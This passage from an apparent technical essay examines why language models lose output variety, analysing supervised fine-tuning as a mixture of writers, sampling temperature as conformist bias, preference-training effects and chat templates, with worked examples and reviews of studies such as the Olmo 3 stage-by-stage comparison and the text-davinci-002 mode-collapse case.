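where fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that person i answers prompt x with y. They assume unlimited data and a model that can fit any distribution. If some people write more than others, the weights follow their shares, so someone who wrote 24% of the demonstrations has a weight of 0.24.

A mixture keeps differences that an average would remove. If half the writers use 6 sentences and half use 10, the ideal model uses 6 half the time and 10 half the time, while a learner who averaged would always use 8. Training on many writers therefore teaches a model to vary its writing unless they already agree, whereas in blending inheritance more sources mean less variety.

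*Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* (Smith, Perfors and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments in which learners heard an invented language where two or more forms alternated unpredictably. Adults tended to reproduce the proportions they had heard (probability matching), while six-year-olds tended to use one form and drop the rest. With enough data, SFT should match proportions as the adults did.

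The rule applies to whole answers as well as single choices. Suppose Ana always opens with sympathy and closes with a question, while Ben starts with the advice and ends there. After a sympathetic opening, the ideal model closes with a question, because only Ana opens that way. A model that had learned how common each habit is, but not which habits go together, would also produce answers that neither Ana nor Ben would write.

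A mixture includes the writers' mistakes. Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated three annotators who labelled multiple-choice questions. In one set-up, one annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two were right 10% of the time. Their alternative to ordinary SFT estimates each annotator's reliability during training and gives less weight to unreliable ones. It did better than ordinary SFT in 152 of 162 simulated set-ups, by 5 percentage points on average. Weighting annotators this way makes sense when each question has one right answer. With open-ended demonstrations, a similar method might treat an unusual but good writer as unreliable and remove variety that the company wanted.

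### Ten writers and their openings

Suppose ten writers each write a tenth of the demonstrations, and each always uses the same opening, which nobody else uses. The ideal model uses each opening 10% of the time. Its collision probability is the sum of the squared probabilities, 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, so its effective number of openings is 1/0.1 = 10. Each writer alone has a collision probability of 1, so all the variety in the model's openings comes from differences between writers.

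Now a style guide recommends an eleventh opening. Every writer uses it 80% of the time and their own favourite otherwise, so the shared opening has a probability of 0.8 and each favourite has 0.02. The collision probability is 0.8² + 10 × 0.02² = 0.644, which leaves about 1.6 effective openings.

In this example the guide, not training, causes all of the loss. About 20 of every 100 answers from the ideal model would still begin with one of the writers' old favourite openings.

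### Temperature and conformist bias

Users don't always get answers in the proportions a model has learned. Before a token is picked, the software usually adjusts the probabilities with a setting called temperature. It raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a lower one shifts probability towards the tokens that were already likely.

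At a temperature of 0.6, the shared opening's 0.8 becomes 0.689 before rescaling, and the ten favourites' total becomes 0.015. After rescaling, the shared opening's share is 0.689/(0.689 + 0.015), or about 98%.

| | Share of the most common opening | Collision probability | Effective openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guide, temperature 1 | 10% | 0.100 | 10 |
| No guide, temperature 0.6 | 10% | 0.100 | 10 |
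| Guide, temperature 1 | 80% | 0.644 | 1.6 |
| Guide, temperature 0.6 | 98% | 0.959 | 1.04 |

A low temperature removes most of the remaining variety with the guide but has no effect without it, because the ten openings are then equally likely at any temperature. The calculation assumes that the first token determines the whole opening. When openings share their first few words, the result depends on where they first differ.

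Conformist bias has the same mathematical form. Kunst and Mesoudi (2024), in *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, model a learner who sees a share x of the population with trait A and the rest with trait B, and who adopts A with probability

P(A) = xᶠ / [xᶠ + (1 − x)ᶠ]

The exponent f measures the strength of conformity, and f = 1 means unbiased copying. Setting f = 1/T gives the temperature formula for two options, so a temperature of 0.6 corresponds to f = 1.67. If 60% of demonstrations use one of two openings, a model at this temperature uses that opening 66% of the time.

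That is strong conformity by the standards of the original theory. *Conformity in mate choice* gives Boyd and Richerson's earlier formula, p = q + Dq(1 − q)(2q − 1), where q is the share with a trait, p is the chance of adopting it, and D runs from 0 to 1. When D = 1, the formula is the copy-the-majority-of-three rule that turned 60% into 64.8%. When the two traits are almost equally common, this rule favours the majority as strongly as a temperature of 0.67 does, and lower temperatures are more conformist than the formula allows.

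Conformity models differ when there are more than two variants. *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution* uses a rule under which every variant with more than an equal share gains. If three openings have shares of 50%, 40% and 10%, an equal share is 33%, so the two most common openings gain. A temperature of 0.6 instead changes the shares to 57%, 39% and 4%, so the second most common opening loses slightly.

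The formulas for conformist bias and temperature are more alike than the processes they describe. Conformist bias accumulates over generations, and in Kunst and Mesoudi's model even f = 1.1 is enough for the most common trait to take over eventually. Temperature changes only a language model's output, not its learned probabilities. Its effect accumulates in the same way only if a developer trains a new model on answers sampled from an old one. Two such rounds at temperature 0.6 are equivalent to one at 0.36, which would bring the shared opening to 99.96%.

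A low temperature can improve a model's output. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved that a model which exactly reproduces a mixture of experts cannot, on average, do better than the best of them. At a low temperature the model approximates a majority vote, which can cancel mistakes that only a few experts make. They trained small models on chess games by players below a maximum rating and tested them against a chess program. Models trained only on players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 played at about 1500 with a temperature near zero. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues relate to less diversity in its data. The majority vote also removes harmless openings that only a minority use.

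Raising the temperature is a poor way to restore variety. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 models and found that most of the probability is on a few valid tokens, followed by a long tail that mixes rare valid tokens with invalid ones. Suppose 1% of the probability in the guide example is spread over 10,000 nonsensical openings. At a temperature of 1.5, the probability of the shared opening falls to about 33%, but the total for the nonsensical openings rises from 1% to 39%. The paper also shows that cutting off the tail doesn't solve the problem, because any cut-off that removes the invalid tokens also removes many valid ones. The losses multiply with every token of a long answer.

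### How far a model's variety can be from its target's

Real SFT uses limited data and never reaches the ideal mixture. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, worked out how much this can matter. They compare a model with its target distribution, the full range of answers from which the demonstrations come, and proved that

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

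C is the collision probability, p the target and q the model. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the amount by which the model's cross-entropy exceeds the lowest possible value. In the camp example, the lowest possible cross-entropy is 0.673 and a model that answers "4" 80% of the time has a cross-entropy of 0.778, so the divergence is 0.105 and its square root is 0.32. The collision probabilities are 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 for the target and 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 for the model. The gap of 0.16 is within the limit.

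The collision probability depends on pairs of answers, so it cannot differ between two sources by more than the total variation distance between their distributions of pairs. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two distributions. Pinsker's inequality limits it to the square root of half the divergence between the pair distributions. Because a pair has twice the divergence of a single answer, this limit equals the square root of the single-answer divergence. The same proof works if any similarity score between 0 and 1 replaces exact matches.

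As SFT lowers the cross-entropy toward its minimum, the model's distribution approaches that of the writers as a group, so its variety must approach theirs.

The limit is of little practical use for long answers, because the divergence adds up over tokens and the formula allows any gap once the total exceeds 1. To keep the total below 1, the average excess loss per token must stay below about 0.056 for an answer of 18 tokens, the median for the prompts that InstructGPT's contractors wrote, and below 0.0033 for an answer of 300 tokens. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is uninformative about their own results for computer programs, which can run to hundreds of tokens.

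### Why limited data can push either way

The formula limits the size of the gap but not its direction. For that, Skobelev and colleagues imagine training many models on separate samples and comparing their average collision probability with the target's:

average C(q) = C(p) + variance + squared bias + alignment

The variance is how much the models' probabilities differ from one training run to another. The bias, b, is their average probabilities minus the target's. Variance and squared bias can only make models more repetitive. The alignment term, 2p·b, is twice the sum, over all answers, of target probability times bias. It is positive when the models overuse answers that are common in the target and negative when they underuse them.

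The camp example shows each term at work. The last row is for models that reproduce the frequencies in ten randomly chosen records.

| Model's probability of "4" | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (the target) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.520 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.680 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 on average, from ten records each | 0.048 | 0 | 0 | 0.568 |

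Even an unbiased sample makes models more repetitive if it is small, because chance will make one answer look more common than it is. But a model can be too varied if it starts with its probability spread widely and training has moved it only part of the way to the target.

To measure the terms, Skobelev and colleagues invented two languages in which they knew the true probability of every next token. For each language, they trained 100 small models at each of 100 sample sizes. In one language, the models started from random settings and were too varied at the smallest sample sizes and too repetitive at most larger ones. In the other, the models had first learned to favour 32 common tokens. With 500 training sequences, their average collision probability was about 4.5 times the target's, mostly because of variance.

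Although SFT has no built-in bias toward repetition or variety, limited data led to repetition far more often than to excess variety in these experiments. The errors may therefore not cancel out when developers have only a small set of demonstrations.

### Surveys and programs

Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned four existing assistants on answers to three large opinion surveys: the US General Social Survey (GSS), the American National Election Studies (ANES) and the World Values Survey (WVS). Each prompt described a person by characteristics such as age, sex, region and education, and asked for one of the listed answers. They divided the model's collision probability by the share of pairs of real respondents with the same characteristics who gave the same answer. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective answers as people do.

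| Model | GSS, before | WVS, before | ANES, before | All three, after training on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 1.00–1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 0.99–1.02 |

These are medians over thousands of question-group combinations. Three of the models started with roughly a third to two thirds of the human variety, and SFT restored almost all of it. Companies had already trained all four models as assistants, so this is good evidence that more SFT can reverse an earlier collapse in variety.

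Training also brought the models' answer distributions much closer to people's, reducing the median total variation distance from between 0.32 and 0.76 to between 0.06 and 0.11. This matters because a model could have the right amount of variety and still give the wrong answers. Some of the people in this comparison had also supplied training data, but the median ratios still ended between 1.01 and 1.08 against respondents whom the researchers had kept out of training.

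Qwen3.5 2B's median ratio on the GSS started near 1, rose to 2.22 with a small amount of training data, and then fell back toward 1. After about 3,000 examples, all the median ratios stayed within 10% of 1. That is only about eight answers for each of the 376 GSS questions, so the models must have learned something general about how widely people's answers vary. But 3,000 demonstrations would probably not be enough for long answers, because writing a paragraph is far harder than choosing a letter from a list.

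The second test used programs people had submitted to coding contests. Exact matches between whole programs are too rare to count, so Skobelev and colleagues compared the programs' structure, ignoring comments, formatting and variable names. On the same problems, the two Gemma models' median ratios went from 1.04 before training to 0.97 after, and from 1.64 to 0.97. The two Qwen models started out too varied, and their ratios rose from 0.74 to 0.92 and from 0.84 to 1.00.

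All four moved closer to 1, although the model that started at 1.04 improved only slightly. The Qwen figures are less reliable because the comparison covered only programs that Python could parse. Python could parse 13.5% of one Qwen model's output before training and 89.7% after. The models also ran with different default settings, so comparisons between them mean little.

### Evidence that SFT narrows models

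Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) seem to find the opposite in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned six models on Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions with example answers, and measured Self-BLEU, the overlap in wording between answers to the same prompt. Fine-tuning raised it in 11 of 12 comparisons. For Mistral 12B, it rose from 11.4 to 22.5 on short stories and from 12.7 to 44.5 on short instructions. The answers also improved, from 3.9 to 4.8 out of 5 on the stories.

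These results are compatible with those of Skobelev and colleagues, because the drop in variety is relative to the model before fine-tuning, not to the target distribution. An OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's answers, so they may well be less varied than a base model's output, some of which is varied only because it is off topic. A model that learned Alpaca's distribution perfectly could therefore show the same drop.

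Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the drop to two faults in training. The model neglects rare patterns in the demonstrations, and it forgets some of what it had learned before. They support this by changing the loss function while keeping the data the same. Giving more weight to poorly predicted tokens lowered Mistral's overlap on short instructions from 44.5 to 29.3. Adding a method meant to reduce forgetting lowered overlap to 21.2, while quality fell only from 4.2 to 4.0.

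The experiment shows that much of the drop is avoidable, but not that ordinary SFT had made the model's answers less varied than the Alpaca data. A loss function that spreads out probabilities would increase variety even if the model had matched its data exactly. To test whether SFT had reduced variety below that of the data, someone would need to collect several independent Alpaca-style answers to each test prompt and compare their overlap with that of the model's answers.

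SFT can also make a model's output more varied. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes a series of solutions to a problem, seeing its earlier attempts each time. The developers then train the model on each solution without the earlier attempts. After this training, the model's independently sampled solutions were more varied on three programming benchmarks. The method uses no human writers, scoring or filtering, so the gain comes from the variety of the demonstrations.

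### One answer per prompt

The survey data contain many people's answers to each question, but most demonstration datasets contain one answer per prompt. In principle, a model can still learn the range of answers from similar prompts. If ten writers answer ten similar complaints about noisy neighbours and nothing in a prompt predicts who answers it, the model does best by spreading its probability over all ten openings.

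It fails if the model memorises its examples, since a memorised answer has a collision probability of 1. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) notes that cross-entropy gives well-calibrated probabilities when the model goes through the data at most once. It also fails if the prompt predicts the writer. A company that sends every legal question to one lawyer and every recipe to one cook may have a varied dataset, but the model will learn only one way of answering each kind of request. Smith and colleagues saw something similar when people passed an invented language down a chain of learners. Two plural markers often both survived, but each noun ended up with only one.

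*Learning to vary* (Groot, Lacunes and Ilia, 2025) tested what several answers per prompt add. The researchers used short passages for which about 40 people had guessed each next word, and measured how much a model's guesses differed from people's, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). Two halves of the same group of people differed by 0.443, which is about the best a model could do.

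| Training | GPT-2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.607 | 0.812 |
| The passage's actual next word | 0.612 | 0.805 |
| The most common human guess | 0.556 | 0.563 |
| All the human guesses | 0.550 | 0.499 |

Training on one continuation per context, the actual next word, hardly changed the models. Training on all the guesses closed about 85% of the gap to the human level for Mistral and about 35% for GPT-2. But training on only the most common guess accounts for most of these gains, so the models improved more by learning what people typically say than by learning how they vary. For Mistral, using all the guesses also provided about 40 times as many training examples as using the actual next word, which may explain part of its larger gain.

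For GPT-2, 16 guesses per context were enough for a substantial improvement. But after training on all the guesses, Mistral was less often right on factual questions that have only one correct answer. Groot and colleagues suggest that developers may have to trade variety on open questions against accuracy on closed ones.

Sorensen and colleagues trained models on a larger scale, using more than 90 tasks in which answers naturally vary, such as opinions, poems and random draws. They then tested models on 22 new tasks with many valid answers and counted the different valid answers in 100 attempts. With only a description of the task, the companies' own assistants averaged 11.7, and the base models, whose answers often didn't fit the task, averaged 5.8. Models trained on the varied data averaged 36.7.

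Their method shows the model several answers in a row, but this was not necessary here. A version that learned only from the first answer after each description, much like ordinary SFT, averaged 37.9. With the same training method and amount of data, the kind of data made a large difference. When Sorensen and colleagues trained on a smaller set of 3,900 examples, varied data gave 21.8 different valid answers and data on tasks with mostly fixed answers gave 12.7.

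### Variety among learners and among answers

The theory of cultural transmission describes variation among learners. It predicts that one-to-many transmission keeps this variation low, so thirty pupils of one teacher will write similar letters. It doesn't predict whether one pupil would write the same letter twice. Mode collapse is a lack of variety among a single learner's answers, so the prediction doesn't automatically apply to it.

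The example of the ten writers shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a company trains ten models, either each on one writer's work or each on the work of all ten.

| Training data | Chance that two answers from one model open alike | Chance that answers from two models open alike |
|---|---|---|
| One writer per model, no guide | 1 | 0 |
| All ten writers, no guide | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One writer per model, with the guide | 0.68 | 0.64 |
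| All ten writers, with the guide | 0.644 | 0.644 |

The ten models in the second row are identical, as the theory predicts for learners who share all their sources, but each gives varied answers. In the first row, the models differ from each other as much as they can, and each opens all its own answers the same way. Similarity between models trained on the same demonstrations would therefore not be evidence of mode collapse.

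Smith and colleagues make the same distinction for speakers. In one of their examples, one person always says "cow fip" and "pig tay" for the plurals, and another always says "cow tay" and "pig fip". Across both speakers, either marker is equally likely after either noun, but a listener who knows which person is speaking can always predict the marker. A learner who ignores the speakers' identities hears only random variation and reproduces it. A model in ordinary SFT is in the same position because it has no record of who wrote what. If a company put the writer's name in each prompt, the ideal model would be consistent for each name and vary only between names.

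Smith and colleagues simulated learners who strongly expected each noun to have one marker. The original proportions survived fairly well after five generations when each learner heard the pooled speech of ten people, but many populations drifted towards a single marker when each learner heard only one person. Pooling many sources can therefore preserve variety even when learners are inclined to remove it.

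In some models of cultural transmission, each learner has a probability of using a behaviour and adjusts it after watching others. *Social learning may lead to population level conformity* (Eriksson, Cownden and Strimling, 2017) shows that a whole population of such learners can drift towards the majority behaviour, or away from it, even if no individual favours the majority as such. The direction depends on the exact rule for adjusting the probability. SFT also adjusts probabilities by a rule, but ideally the result does not drift in either direction.

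The older transmission models can still apply if each answer is treated as a pupil. Answers from an ideal model at a temperature of 1 are like newcomers who each copy one randomly chosen writer, and answers at a lower temperature are like conformists. The writers are then the parent generation, and the model's answers are the next one. The style guide affects those answers through the writers' combined output, which includes both the differences between writers and the variation within each writer's work. In the earlier sentence-count example, the guide cut the variance among different writers' answers to one prompt from 7 to 3, so the variance among the ideal model's repeated answers to that prompt would also fall from 7 to 3.

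## At which stage of training variety is lost

If a style guide makes a model uniform through its demonstrations, the model should lose variety during SFT, and lose more when the demonstrations are more alike. A loss during preference training would need another explanation. Companies also give guidelines to the people who rate answers, so a guide could still contribute to that loss by influencing which answers raters reward.

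### The case of text-davinci-002

An early dispute about which stage of training reduces variety concerned text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered to developers in 2022. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by a researcher who writes as Janus, described the model's repetitive behaviour. When Janus asked "Are bugs real?", the model nearly always replied that there was no one answer to this question, even at a temperature of 1. It often gave a single next token a probability above 99%. When Janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97. The older model davinci, which had no fine-tuning, spread its choices fairly evenly, though 42 was slightly more likely.

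Janus also altered the model's answers partway through and let it continue. The text usually reflected the change for a while, then returned to almost the same ending, that each individual must decide whether bugs are real. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the answers were nonsense.

Janus originally blamed RLHF in the title, then learned that OpenAI had not trained the model that way and published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. OpenAI's statements support the correction. In a footnote to *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI wrote that the InstructGPT models it offered to customers used a "similar but slightly different training method" from the one in its research paper. It named the method later, in an index of its models. According to a reader's comment on the correction, the index described text-davinci-002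 as trained by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model answers that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* refers to the same index and gives the same description, adding that OpenAI used RLHF for the next model, text-davinci-003.

So a model can become very repetitive without RLHF of its own, as the hypothesis requires. But the case doesn't show that human writers were responsible. When another reader asked where the highly rated answers came from, Jan Leike of OpenAI replied that they came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. If some of those models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have copied their habits. Keeping only answers with the top score could also make the training data more uniform than the writers' own demonstrations.

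Janus's first guess was close to the style-guide hypothesis. The demonstrations might have taught the model to answer controversial questions without alienating anybody, and "Are bugs real?" might have looked like one. The Polish guide's rule about coffee and tea would teach this kind of answer. Janus came to doubt this explanation because the model was also repetitive where demonstrations were unlikely to have taught it anything specific, such as in random numbers and in a comic story about a lawyer hired by a chatbot, in which the narrator kept leaving.

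Some of these observations did not hold up well. In *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, researchers at Janus's former company, Conjecture, found that text-davinci-003 did not favour 97, and that no model was consistently the most repetitive across several prompts. The narrator of the lawyer story usually left even when davinci wrote it. Commenters pointed out that the base model of text-davinci-002 was code-davinci-002, not davinci, so Janus's comparisons with davinci do not isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

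One commenter found text-davinci-003's poems far more alike than text-davinci-002's, and so disagreed with the researchers' conclusion. The researchers had measured how uncertain the models were about the next token. This measure can miss repetition across whole texts, such as when a model could word each sentence in many ways but ends every story with a wedding.

*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) examined 4,374 whole stories from three OpenAI models, one for each combination of model, prompt wording, type of story, intended reader and four characteristics of an imagined author, such as education and gender. Software that groups texts by shared vocabulary found no coherent topic in most stories by davinci-instruct-beta, which had only had SFT, or by text-davinci-003. The stories by gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the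 time, fell into many specific groups. The same names, such as Amara, kept recurring whatever author the prompt asked for.

The two earlier models, one trained with SFT alone and the other with SFT followed by RLHF, didn't show this repetition, so Hamilton's study doesn't identify which stage causes it. He suspected "overalignment", but OpenAI had changed several things between the models. He had only one story per combination from each model, so he measured similarity between answers to different prompts rather than between repeated answers to the same prompt.

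### Olmo 3 stage by stage

Finding the stage at which variety is lost requires intermediate versions of a model, which developers rarely release. The Olmo 3 developers did release them, and Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions with 7 billion parameters each. One was the base model. Three came from successive stages of the Think line, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and three came from the Instruct line, which answers directly. The other six, which Karouzos and colleagues call RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO.

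The 15 tasks covered summaries, programs, mathematics, stories, general instructions and questions on which people's values differ. Each model answered every prompt 16 times. Karouzos and colleagues removed the written reasoning and measured the average distance in meaning between the final answers. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over all tasks.

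| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

SFT accounts for the largest loss of variety in both lines that had it. By the Vendi score, the base model's 16 answers were equivalent to about 3.4 unrelated ones, and the finished models' answers to about 1.8. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the figure fell to about 1.3.

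The percentages understate DPO's effect on the Instruct line, which entered DPO with 62% of the base model's diversity and lost 23 points, or 37% of what it still had. DPO removed only about a tenth of the Think line's remaining diversity. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that when a model's answers are already alike, both the better and worse answers in a pair are close to what it usually writes, so DPO has little left to suppress.

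The small increase in variety during Think's reinforcement learning came mostly from programming and summaries. In the Instruct line, the same stage reduced variety further, and on GSM8K it removed 37% of the base model's diversity. The same method can therefore have opposite effects depending on the state of the starting model.

RL-Zero's 93% doesn't establish that rewards are harmless and that SFT causes the loss, because these models had also changed much less in other ways. They solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A judging model picked their stories over the base model's only half the time, as expected if the two were equally good. RL-Zero shows that some reinforcement learning leaves variety largely intact, but not that it could produce an assistant as useful as the others without losing any variety.

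The measurements also depend on the temperature, which Karouzos and colleagues set to 0.6 for every model. As the example of the ten writers showed, a temperature this low hardly affects a model whose probability is spread evenly, but removes most of the remaining variety from one with a clear favourite. Some of the 62% may therefore come from the sampling, and the loss could be smaller at a temperature of 1.

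### Two teachers or many

The SFT data make this study look like a test of how the number of teachers affects variety. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning examples for Think, while the roughly 2.2 million examples for Instruct came from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's larger loss of variety to its narrow range of sources and advise developers who value variety to avoid relying on one or two teachers. The mixture rule for SFT also predicts that a narrower range of sources leads to a larger loss, unless the sources agree.

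However, the two lines started from different models. The developers began Instruct's SFT with the Think model that had already been through SFT, which had 38% of the base model's diversity. After the second round of SFT, the model had 62% of the base model's diversity. The multi-source data therefore raised diversity, recovering a median of 40% of the loss across the tasks. It is unknown what the same data would have done to the base model. It might have kept more than 62% of its diversity, because it would not have gone through the Think stage, or less, because a collapsed model may respond differently to retraining.

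The recovery still suggests that SFT does not narrow a model on every dataset. If it did, a second round should have narrowed the model further. In Skobelev and colleagues' survey experiments, SFT also restored the variety that assistants had lost.

The data also differed in kind. Think learned from long reasoning, while Instruct learned from direct answers and from examples of calling other software. Karouzos and colleagues tested one part of this difference by making the Think models skip their reasoning. Accuracy fell by 8% to 32% on six tasks with checkable answers, but the final answers became hardly more varied. Stories became slightly more varied. So reasoning before answering does not explain the uniformity. This test cannot separate the effect of the number of teachers from that of the subjects and difficulty of their examples.

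Counting teachers is hard here too, because the three models named as sources for Instruct all come from OpenAI and their outputs may be more alike than those of three unrelated writers. As with the village elders, several sources that agree closely are little better than one. All the teachers had also been fine-tuned. A company's writers may keep their own habits despite a shared guide, whereas a fine-tuned model may pass on a collapse from its own training. Similarly, SFT may have passed on to text-davinci-002 a collapse caused by an earlier stage of another model's training.

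The two lines also ended at nearly the same level, 38% and 34%, because DPO and reinforcement learning removed Instruct's earlier advantage. For these two lines, the SFT data affected when variety disappeared more than how much was left.

### Studies that point to preference training

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They used about 120,000 posts with summaries for SFT and about 64,000 comparisons between summaries to train a reward model. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. The models with RLHF produced substantially less varied summaries of the same post than those with SFT alone. Summaries of different posts were also more alike after RLHF on some measures, but the difference was smaller.

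Reddit users write their own summaries and have no common employer, so the Reddit data are close to the opposite of what a style-guide project would produce. Uniform demonstrations cannot explain the variety lost during RLHF here. But a guide could have influenced the next stage of training, because contractors compared the summaries using a shared list of criteria. The loss could come from those criteria, the contractors' own tastes or the training method.

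Kirk and colleagues found a similar result in instruction-following models. Those models had learned from demonstrations by text-davinci-003, a single teacher that had itself been trained with RLHF. Both experiments compare SFT with RLHF, so they show how much variety RLHF removed but not how much SFT had already removed.

In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn and colleagues gave 53 story premises to two earlier generations of Olmo models. They collected 50 stories per premise from the base models and after each later stage of training. Both SFT and DPO reduced variety, and the last stage, which rewarded checkable answers, had little effect. DPO caused a much steeper drop than SFT in the share of human stories that fell within the range of the model's own stories.

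Each of the 50 stories began with the first 20 tokens of a different human story, because base models often failed to write a story without such an opening. The openings added some variety that no stage of training could remove, so all the losses of variety may look smaller than they would with identical prompts. The openings affected every version of the models equally, so they do not explain why DPO had the larger effect.

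The results of Guo, Shang and Clavel's 2025 benchmark of linguistic diversity differ more from those on Olmo 3. Karouzos and colleagues cite the benchmark as finding that SFT has a minimal effect on diversity, and argue that this depends on how broad the SFT data are. The results may also differ because researchers measure different kinds of variety. On Olmo 3, variety of wording stayed stable or rose while variety of meaning fell. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony and colleagues, 2024) separates variety in the predicted next token from variety in the finished answers, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

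These studies therefore contradict each other less than their headline findings suggest. SFT should remove a lot of variety when the demonstrations are much narrower than the base model's output, and preference training should remove a lot when SFT has left variety to remove. To show which stage matters more for an assistant built on human writing, a developer would have to train two copies of one base model, one on guided demonstrations and the other on unguided ones, and then give both the same preference training. If the guided copy were still less varied at the end, the style guide would have had a lasting effect on variety, but if the two were equally varied, preference training would have erased that effect.

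### Raters who prefer typical text

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people who compare answers tend to favour typical text even when it is no better, because familiar wording is easy to read and familiar ideas are easy to accept. Preference training would then make a model overproduce whatever was already common.

The mathematics resembles conformist bias. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the model it started with. Let β be the strength of this penalty, and suppose raters add a bonus of α times the logarithm of an answer's original probability. If answers are otherwise equally good, the best possible model under this objective raises each original probability to the power

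1 + α/β

and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the bonus and the penalty are equally strong, the exponent is 2, and an answer with a probability of 60% against one alternative rises to 69%. If the bonus is four times as strong as the penalty, it rises to 88%. Nothing about this requires the raters to have read the same guide, or the writers to have written alike.

The explanations differ in which answers should become more common. A preference for typical text favours answers that were already probable under the base model, whereas a style guide can require unusual ones. Suppose a guide required every answer to open with a question, which the base model seldom did. If the finished model nearly always opened that way, a general preference for typical text could not have started the pattern, though it could have strengthened it once SFT had made it common. Researchers could also show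 pairs of equally good answers to people who had never seen the guide, and check whether they chose the one more probable under the base model.

The random numbers from text-davinci-002 are weak evidence against this mechanism. The model's usual answer was 97, while davinci's most common answer was 42, but davinci was the wrong base model for the comparison. With other prompts, 42 was often the most common answer from text-davinci-002 too.

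### Rewards with a single peak

Even raters with no taste for typical text can cause a collapse if the training method turns slight preferences into large differences. With the same penalty, the best possible model multiplies an answer's original probability by

e^(reward/β)

and rescales. Kirk and colleagues used β = 0.05. In the usual way of training a reward model, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one answer to the other. The table shows what follows for two answers that were equally probable after SFT.

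| Raters who prefer answer A | Difference in reward | Share of A in the best possible model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 51% | 0.04 | 69% |
| 52.5% | 0.10 | 88% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 98% |

Raters who are almost evenly divided can therefore produce a model that nearly always gives one answer. Real training stops before this optimum, so the actual shift is smaller. GX-Chen and colleagues argued in 2026 that objectives of this kind are designed to collapse. In Karouzos and colleagues' summary of that argument, the target has a single peak.

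If 55% of writers open with sympathy and 45% with advice, the ideal model after SFT keeps those proportions. But if 55% of raters prefer sympathy, the ideal model after RLHF with this penalty opens with it almost every time. The finished model could therefore be very uniform even if, as Llama 2's developers remark, each person writes with significant variation.

Some rewards can be earned in full by many different answers. When a program only has to pass its tests, for example, all passing programs get the same reward. If training penalizes moving away from the starting model, the optimum keeps those programs in their original proportions. Without that penalty, any mixture of them is equally good. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used rewards of this sort without the penalty, which may be why Think regained a little variety. But the Instruct line lost variety on GSM8K, so these conditions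 don't guarantee it. Training can still settle on the correct answer it happens to find most often.

A developer could distinguish this cause from transmission by keeping the demonstrations fixed and changing only the reward. Giving equally good answers exactly the same score, or strengthening the penalty, should restore variety if the peak is responsible, but should make little difference if the demonstrations had already removed the alternatives.

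### Chat templates

Assistants receive prompts in a chat template, a fixed format with markers that show where the user's message ends and the answer begins. Every demonstration used such a template, so it may cue the style of answer that followed it in training. *The Price of Format* (2025), by Yun and colleagues, presents the format itself as a cause of lost diversity.

In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn and colleagues measured the chat template's effect separately by asking five assistants for the same stories with the template and as plain text to complete. The template reduced variety in every comparison except one, Llama 3.1 8B on a measure of wording. But even without the template, all five assistants wrote less varied stories than their base models, so the rest of the loss must come from the assistants' training.

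Janus had noticed something similar with text-davinci-002. Its random numbers were fairly evenly distributed when the prompt looked like a Python interpreter session, but much less so when Janus put the same code into a chat. *Mysteries of mode collapse* also notes that questions and instructions, the formats most likely to resemble the training data, were especially likely to produce repetitive answers.

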